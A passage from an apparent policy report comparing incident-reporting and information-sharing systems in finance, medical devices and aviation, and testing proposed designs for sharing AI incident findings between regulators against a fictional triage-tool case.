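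The first year's data also had gaps and errors. About 15% of the incidents notified in 2025 had no final report by the February 2026 cut-off, and the totals exclude them. Some firms entered dates in fields meant for sums of money. One firm applied the criteria differently from the rest for so long that it inflated the figure for its whole sector. These problems occurred in a field with standard forms and years of earlier reporting, so AI regulators should expect more of them.

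The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, has tried to reduce such differences between countries. In April 2025 it published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of fields and definitions for reports from financial firms to authorities. Each authority decides how much of it to adopt. FIRE can make reports comparable, but it doesn't include a system for sending them between authorities or give authorities legal permission to share them.

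The European Supervisory Authorities describe how firms restored services and what they changed afterwards, but do not count how often a report led a supervisor to order a repair, inspect a supplier or warn another authority. They call the common framework a key element of timely awareness, which is plausible given the forwarding duty.

### The EU's planned entry point does not cover AI reports

The European Commission has proposed that companies file several kinds of incident report through one EU portal, run by the cybersecurity agency ENISA. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* lists reports under the general cybersecurity directive, the financial reports just described, and reports of personal data breaches, incidents affecting electronic identity services, and incidents at critical infrastructure operators. Reports under the AI Act are not on the list, and *Regulatory Simplification*,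 by the telecoms company Telefónica, also notes that AI incident reporting is "not yet included".

In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to add it, along with a single template and a common 72-hour deadline. The association's main concern is paperwork, since companies now file premature updates to meet different deadlines when they could be fixing the incident.

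Even the portal is in doubt. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that several member states rejected an EU-level system as too complex and a risk to national security. A compromise in June 2026 would let each country set up its own entry point if the national systems could work together, while ENISA ran an information point. A paper by the Council of the EU (2026) singled out the article on national entry points for discussion on 15 June. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament come next, White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The list of laws could therefore still change.

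Adding the AI Act to the portal, whose slogan is "report once, share many", would help companies more than regulators. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the reports would go to the recipients that each law already names. A banking supervisor with no right to an AI Act report today would not gain that right through the portal.

The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a portal for reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. According to Wei and Heim, it forwards each report to the agencies concerned. Its staff can do this because they can usually tell from the event who needs to know. That may be harder with an AI incident, since an official who read that two patients had arrived late at a hospital would have no reason to forward the report to a banking supervisor, even if a bank used the same AI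 system.

### Aviation, and why pilots confide in NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from people such as pilots who have made mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, leaves the running of the system entirely to NASA. NASA removes details that identify the reporter, studies the reports and issues feedback on hazards. With certain exceptions, the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year.

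Suppose a pilot briefly flew at the wrong altitude and nobody noticed. Nothing happens to her if she keeps quiet, but if she tells the FAA, it may punish her, and most of the benefit goes to other pilots. If she reports to NASA instead, she doesn't have to trust a promise not to punish her, because NASA has no power to fine her or take away her licence. She also gets some protection from liability, which gives her a positive reason to report.

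Pilots' candour with NASA depends on three things: NASA can't punish them, it removes their names from reports, and a rule limits how the FAA can use the reports. Without the last two protections, a pilot who reported to NASA would be no safer than one who wrote to the FAA directly. An AI safety institute can't punish developers either, but in most countries no equivalent rule binds the regulators who might receive its findings, so developers have less reason to be open with it than pilots have with NASA.

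Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. NASA also runs a confidential system for the Federal Railroad Administration, modelled on the one for aviation, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Companies may stay away if they see no results from reporting, even when a trusted holder makes it safe.

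Anonymity also has drawbacks. Some people fear exposure even when nobody else can learn who they are, and investigators may be unable to ask an anonymous reporter further questions. Such follow-up matters less for learning about a common hazard than for establishing what one company did wrong. The medical device exchange takes the opposite approach, using a form that lists the manufacturer, the model and a contact at the regulator.

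The FAA has a second arrangement, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), for finding patterns that are not visible in single reports. ASIAS began in 2007 and pools airlines' flight data and employee reports with government data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes identifying details. The FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data for enforcement, and representatives of the industry and the FAA jointly decide what to study.

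Pooled flight data include flights that went normally, so analysts can calculate rates. Ten terrain warnings near one airport could be alarming or trivial, depending on whether there were a thousand landings or a million. An airline can also compare its rate with the average without learning any competitor's rate.

The separation that protects airlines can also keep useful information from regulators. In 2013, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspectors still had only limited access to ASIAS. The two million reports to NASA are good evidence that people in aviation trust its reporting system, but their number doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. Wei and Heim also cite research finding that the system produced information unavailable elsewhere. This is closer to evidence of usefulness, but it is still not a record of decisions made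 using that information.

### What nine industries have in common

Many industries divide the work as aviation does. Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run the mandatory reporting systems for companies, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run voluntary ones meant for learning. Eight of the nine industries they studied did not rely on independent databases alone. Their cases come from the United States, and they chose industries with robust reporting, so failures like the one in rail are probably more common than the sample suggests.

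Many of these industries have several reporting channels, because different people see different parts of a problem. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

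Companies respond closely to the wording of a reporting duty. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, and firms relied on the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that ended the exemption for such cases saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. This is among the better evidence that a reporting rule reduces harm, although it concerns firms' reports to government, not exchange between authorities.

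### Conditions that AI lacks

The device exchange relies on products staying the same long enough for regulators to compare reports. Two authorities can check whether they mean the same batch of hip implants. But a developer can update an AI model without changing its name, so a French regulator in June and a Japanese one in July might be discussing different behaviour. Banks also change their software constantly, but reporting under the resilience act still works because the duty to report depends on effects such as hours of downtime.

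That solution requires regulators to agree on how to measure harm. Device regulators count deaths and serious injuries, and financial supervisors count affected clients and lost hours. They would struggle to agree how much harm a chatbot does when it omits a warning from its fortieth message, especially if most users ignore the warning. The two late patients would count under the device rules only once someone had linked them to the tool.

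Comparing how often incidents happen requires many similar events and a count of normal use. Airlines record millions of flights that follow much the same procedures. Chatbot conversations vary far more, and a regulator doesn't know how many of them reach forty messages. Developers could supply part of this information from their logs, as Anthropic did when it searched its test records. In this respect, AI incidents may be easier to study than medical ones, which often leave no record unless somebody writes one. But the logs belong to the companies, and users' conversations may be private.

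Removing names also works less well when there are few companies. An anonymous pilot could be any of thousands, but only a few developers train the most advanced models. Any informed reader could have identified OpenAI from an account of the Hugging Face break-in, even with its name deleted. For AI, limiting how a regulator may use a report will probably protect the company better than trying to hide who sent it.

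Competition may make AI developers less willing to report incidents. Wei and Heim doubt that developers would support a voluntary system as airlines do, noting that developers have been reluctant to share even basic information about their models. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. The FAA also had real regulatory powers while it cooperated closely with airlines. A small institute that tried the same approach could become dependent on the companies it was meant to learn from.

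## Proposed designs for AI, tested against the evidence

Few people in the field dispute that authorities and companies should share more about AI failures. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts rank ways of making AI more secure. Trusted systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. People in the field agree much less on who should run such a system, and governments have not yet tried most of the proposed designs on failures of AI models.

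### Thurnherr's tiers and the risk of losing access

Thurnherr proposes that a safety institute ask two questions before sharing useful information with the international network of institutes: whether the information includes company secrets or sensitive research, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either is yes, it shares the information with a few trusted allies at most. If an answer is unclear, it decides case by case.

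The fictional finding is an unclear case because the institute produced it itself, but under a confidential agreement with the developer. People might also learn from a leak that long conversations weaken a model's safeguards.

An official could apply this test in minutes. But Thurnherr wrote it for institutes that do similar work, so it leaves out whether the recipient could prevent harm. The main reason to tell a medical device regulator about the triage tool is that the regulator can prevent harm by taking it off the market.

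The fear of losing access is also strongest here. By May 2026, every major American developer was voluntarily letting CAISI test its unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). A developer might stop if its results reached an enforcer.

An institute can reduce this risk by naming, in the testing agreement, the authorities it will tell about a danger to health. The developer then can't complain of a broken promise, though it might refuse to sign. Legislators can also make governments less dependent on developers' goodwill. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, includes incident reporting and independent audits, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The objection is weaker for a model already on sale, because patients and customers can report its failures to a regulator anyway.

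### A common reporting format

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* recommends that international bodies help countries apply the framework. It favours national systems that can exchange data, rather than identical rules everywhere. The document records a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, where its recommendations had notable support but not consensus.

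It also suggests adding standard AI codes to the forms each sector already uses. A hospital's incident form might then have a box for the AI system involved. If staff had filled it in for both late patients, the device regulator could have found the two reports with one search.

A shared reporting form is cheap and would help authorities compare reports. But a doctor fills in the box about AI only if she suspects that the tool contributed to the incident, and the form doesn't give anyone permission to send the report to another authority.

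### A central hub

A hub collects reports from many sources and passes them to whoever needs them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, modelled on the centres that companies in the same industry use to warn each other of cyberattacks. In February 2026 an official said there was no timeline for creating it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The centre would handle threats to AI security, so it might not cover a model that forgets its warnings. The Future Society wants such centres to cover accidents and near misses too, and to remove names before sharing reports. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which whoever finds a problem tells a coordinator, who then tells those who can defend against it.

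The United States already has a hub for software flaws that AI has helped to find, called Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) launched in July. Its operators check the reports, merge duplicates and pass the results to software makers through an existing disclosure platform, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The operators cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.

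SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that at the launch the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September three departments and agencies were managing the programme together. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. A software flaw also suits a hub better than the fictional defect does, because a software flaw usually has one maker and a patch, whereas either the model's developer or the maker of the triage tool might be able to restore the missing warnings.

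Companies also share information with each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, arranged an agreement under which its members exchange information on weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the trial. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* credits the scheme with concrete improvements but gives no example. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report to regulators. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but pilots' candour with NASA, which does not regulate them, suggests that it is right.

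### A college for each model

Nobody appears to have published a full plan for a standing college of authorities for each major model. *From principles to practice* comes close to such a plan, arguing for coordinated international supervision of language models. The idea of a college is adapted from banking, where members of supervisory colleges met regularly but left little evidence that their meetings changed decisions.

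For a general-purpose model in the EU, the AI Office could convene the college. The members would be the national authorities whose sectors use the model and any institute that tests it. The developer would give them a list of the regulated products built on the model and keep it up to date. Each member would receive the same findings and tell the others what it did about them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives a good reason for such a body. A change in a shared AI system can affect many firms at once without any single firm seeing the pattern. Britain's Mills Review recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority build an AI-enabled system to spot such patterns, but the authority would see only the financial half of the fictional case.

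A college might begin without a statute. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks by agreement and expelled those that failed. Statute later took over this role. A developer could likewise agree to a college by contract, but it could also let the contract lapse.

The workload may be a bigger problem. If 15 models each had a college that met four times a year, an authority that belonged to all of them would attend 60 meetings a year. If there were instead one college for each of five developers, it would attend 20.

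### An independent investigator and safe harbours

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. A GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara took up the idea in September 2026. It proposed requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, specifying which data developers must preserve, and requiring developers to plan repairs that officials would then check.

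If the investigator reported to every authority concerned, they would all work from the same account rather than the separate company briefings they relied on after the Hugging Face break-in. But an investigator starts work only once somebody has recognised an incident, so no investigation would begin in the fictional case, where nobody has.

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company will not face certain consequences for reporting. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the policy institute IAPS, combines protection from liability with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The Future Society proposes a separate protection under competition law, so that developers can warn each other without facing accusations of collusion.

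American practice shows how fragile these promises can be. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share signs of cyberattacks and ways to block them, is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). In November the White House task force discussed how companies could report AI-powered attacks without legal worries, but adopted no new protection. The Department of Homeland Security has also revived a council for talks with infrastructure companies, without the liability protection its predecessor offered. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's sharing centre, says in Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that industry leaders had relied on that protection to speak candidly.

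A safe harbour also has to bind every authority that receives the report. If the AI Office promises not to fine developers for what they admit, but a medical regulator can use the same admission to ban a product, careful lawyers will advise developers to admit little.

### Labels, deadlines and "ask us" alerts

All these designs need rules for handling individual pieces of information. Cybersecurity agencies label theirs with the Traffic Light Protocol:

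| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it |
| Amber + strict | Those in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same, and clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community |
| Clear | Anyone |

The institute could mark its transcripts "amber + strict" and a one-page summary "green". These labels are a convention and do not override secrecy law. They show who may see information but not what a recipient may do with it, so an AI version would need a second label, such as "clue only" or "may serve as evidence". CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. It explains how CISA will act on the information it receives, so a company can judge the consequences before sharing.

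Originator consent could have a deadline. The authority that supplied a finding might have ten days to refuse further sharing, with written reasons, and silence would count as agreement. The *Meta* judgment treats silence in a similar way when a competition authority consults a data protection authority. Under the EU's financial markets rules, however, the sender can require its express agreement, so silence would not be enough for some of a banking supervisor's files.

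A summary without model details is often easier to share, since British and EU financial secrecy rules exempt summaries that don't identify anyone. For example, the institute might write that some general-purpose models stop giving medical warnings after about forty messages. If 12 triage tools were on the market and each took two days to test, the device regulator would need 24 days to test them all, compared with two if it knew which tool to examine. Testing them all would be slow but feasible, and might reveal the same fault in other tools.

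An even smaller message would be "ask us about this model", with only the model's name, a contact person and perhaps the urgency of the matter. A regulator that received it could then request a finding it would otherwise never have heard of, and could give a clear reason for the request.

But the alert itself could be confidential, because news that officials are worried about a model might hurt its developer. An institute could remove the stigma by sending an alert for every model it tested, but then regulators could not tell from the alerts which models had raised concerns.

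A medical regulator could also lend the institute a member of staff, who would see at once why a missing warning about chest pain matters. She would still need a legal gateway to share that information with the medical regulator. *Who Can Say No?* goes further and proposes placing supervisors inside the developer, as in banking. Staff who work that closely with companies may come to share their outlook or hope to earn industry salaries, a risk that GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges.

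### The triage tool and the bank adviser under three designs

A timetable for the fictional case shows where each design loses time. It rests on these assumptions, all of them invented except the 30 days, which is the AI Office's deadline under Article 75(3) of the AI Act:

- The institute has its result on day 0 and is willing to share it. The law allows every exchange that a design requires.
- The institute takes 5 days to write a summary, which mentions both medical and financial advice.
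- An authority without a list of products takes 30 days to find out which ones use the model.
- It takes 10 days to repeat the test on a product.
- The institute has 10 days to object to onward sharing, uses all of them, and does not object.
- Under bilateral agreements, the institute has an agreement only with the device regulator. That regulator waits for its own test result before it asks to warn the banking supervisor.
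- The hub takes 10 days to check the summary, then sends all authorities an "ask us" alert. The regulators request the summary the same day and start looking for products.
- College members already have a complete list of products.

| | Bilateral agreements | Central hub | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device regulator gets the summary | Day 5 | Day 25 | Day 5 |
| Device regulator has tested the triage tool | Day 45 | Day 55 | Day 15 |
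| Banking supervisor gets the summary | Day 55 | Day 25 | Day 5 |
| Banking supervisor has tested the adviser | Day 95 | Day 55 | Day 15 |
| AI Office gets the summary | Never, unless someone chooses to send it | Day 25, if it asks | Day 5 |
| What stays hidden | The defect, from every authority outside the chain | The details, from any authority that does not ask | Any product missing from the list |

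The college is fastest, mainly because it has a list of which products use which model. Without the list, its members would finish testing on day 45, no sooner than the device regulator does under a bilateral agreement. If every design had the list, the device regulator would finish on day 15 and the banking supervisor on day 35 under a bilateral agreement, and both would finish on day 35 with a hub. A register of this kind would therefore save more time than any choice between the designs. The Future Society recommends a public register of AI systems in high-stakes fields that would name each system's developer and deployer and record how the system had changed.

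None of the designs automatically reveals the two late patients. To find them, the device regulator has to ask hospitals about delays after long conversations, which it can do only once it knows that the tool uses the model. It learns this on day 35 under a bilateral agreement, day 45 with a hub and day 5 in a college.

**Bilateral agreements** can fail at the second step, because a device regulator that has dealt with its own product may never think of the bank. Covering the institute and six other authorities would also take 21 agreements.

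**The hub** can fail if it receives more reports than its staff can check. Suppose 40 arrive each week and the staff can check 30. After 12 weeks the backlog is 120, so a new report waits four weeks, and every later date in the hub's column slips by the same amount. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting duties can bury important signals in this way.

The backlog would never form if at least 10 of the 40 reports were duplicates that software could merge, though staff should still count the duplicates as clues to a common cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending only a brief notice at first when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, and providing the details later or on request. This would also shorten the queue, since staff would study in depth only the cases that looked serious from the notices.

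Wide sharing also raises the risk of leaks. GovAI concedes that sharing information with supervisors creates security weaknesses. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking the summary, the chance that at least one of six recipients in a college would leak it is about 5.9%. Under the hub's alert system, the summary might go only to the hub and the two regulators that asked for it, which would lower the chance to about 3%. Attackers would learn little from the alert itself. The college is faster partly because it informs people who may not need to know, and for a finding about dangerous cyber capabilities, the extra speed might not justify the extra risk of a leak.

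**The college** can fail if the developer's list is incomplete. The bank may have bought its adviser from a supplier that rents the model through a cloud company, so the developer might not know that the bank uses its model. Members may also rely too heavily on the institute's one test. Thurnherr calls this danger a research "monoculture", and the timetable reduces it because each regulator runs its own test.

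The regulators' own tests also resolve the objection that shared findings may be unusable in enforcement. As in the Spanish banks case, a regulator can treat the finding as a clue and collect its own evidence. This takes 10 days in the timetable, but the developer could update the model during that time, and the regulator might then find nothing wrong. GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data would help if they required developers to keep old versions available for testing. The institute can also help by storing its transcripts and recording the exact version it used.

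### Would the designs have prevented the failures in finance?

The Wirecard case had four causes: legal bars, misreadings of the law, unclear roles and inattention. A fifth problem appears in the formal models, where an authority may gain by staying silent.

| Design | Legal bar | Misread law | Unclear role | Inattention | Gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurnherr's tiers | Remains | Officials get a simple test | Remains | Remains | Remains |
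| Common format | Remains | Remains | Remains | Similar reports are easier to match | Remains |
| Hub | Needs gateways in and out | Specialist staff can learn the rules | One more body may add confusion | Forwarding is someone's job, but queues form | Smaller if use limits apply |
| College | Needs a gateway covering all members | Members can agree on a reading | Members can appoint a lead authority | A contact at each authority, but many meetings | May grow, because enforcers attend |
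| Investigator | Its statute can name the recipients | Its statute can settle doubts | Clear once a case opens | No help before a case opens | Smaller, if it cannot punish |
| Safe harbour | Remains | Written terms reduce doubt | Remains | Remains | Smaller for developers, unchanged for institutes |

No design removes a legal bar by itself. A hub or college without a gateway would hold information it could not pass on, as BaFin did with FREP. Legislators would have to write the gateway first, and two authorities could then use it even without a hub or college.

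Inattention is harder to fix by law. An alert from a hub could get lost inside an authority, as the April 2019 complaint about Wirecard did at BaFin. Each authority could name an official who must record by a fixed date whether the authority will act, ask for more information or do nothing. This would require few resources and would produce the record of decisions that bank colleges and the medical device exchange lack.

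The timetable was based on the assumption that the institute was willing to share. In the invented figures used earlier, the institute valued a warning to the medical regulator at 2 units and expected to lose 5 units of the developer's goodwill. Suppose it values a warning to the banking supervisor at 1 unit and would value hospital reports at 4 units.

Under a bilateral agreement, the device regulator can make those reports conditional on receiving the finding. The institute gains 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 unit by sharing, so it shares. In a college, the institute receives the reports whether or not it shares, so they give it no reason to. Sharing would leave it with 2 + 1 − 5 = −2 units, so it stays silent. The college, the fastest design on paper, therefore gives the institute less reason to share. If a use limit bound every member and cut the loss of goodwill to 1 unit, the institute would gain 2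 units by sharing and would do so. It would also share under a duty to do so if the expected penalty for silence were more than 2 units.
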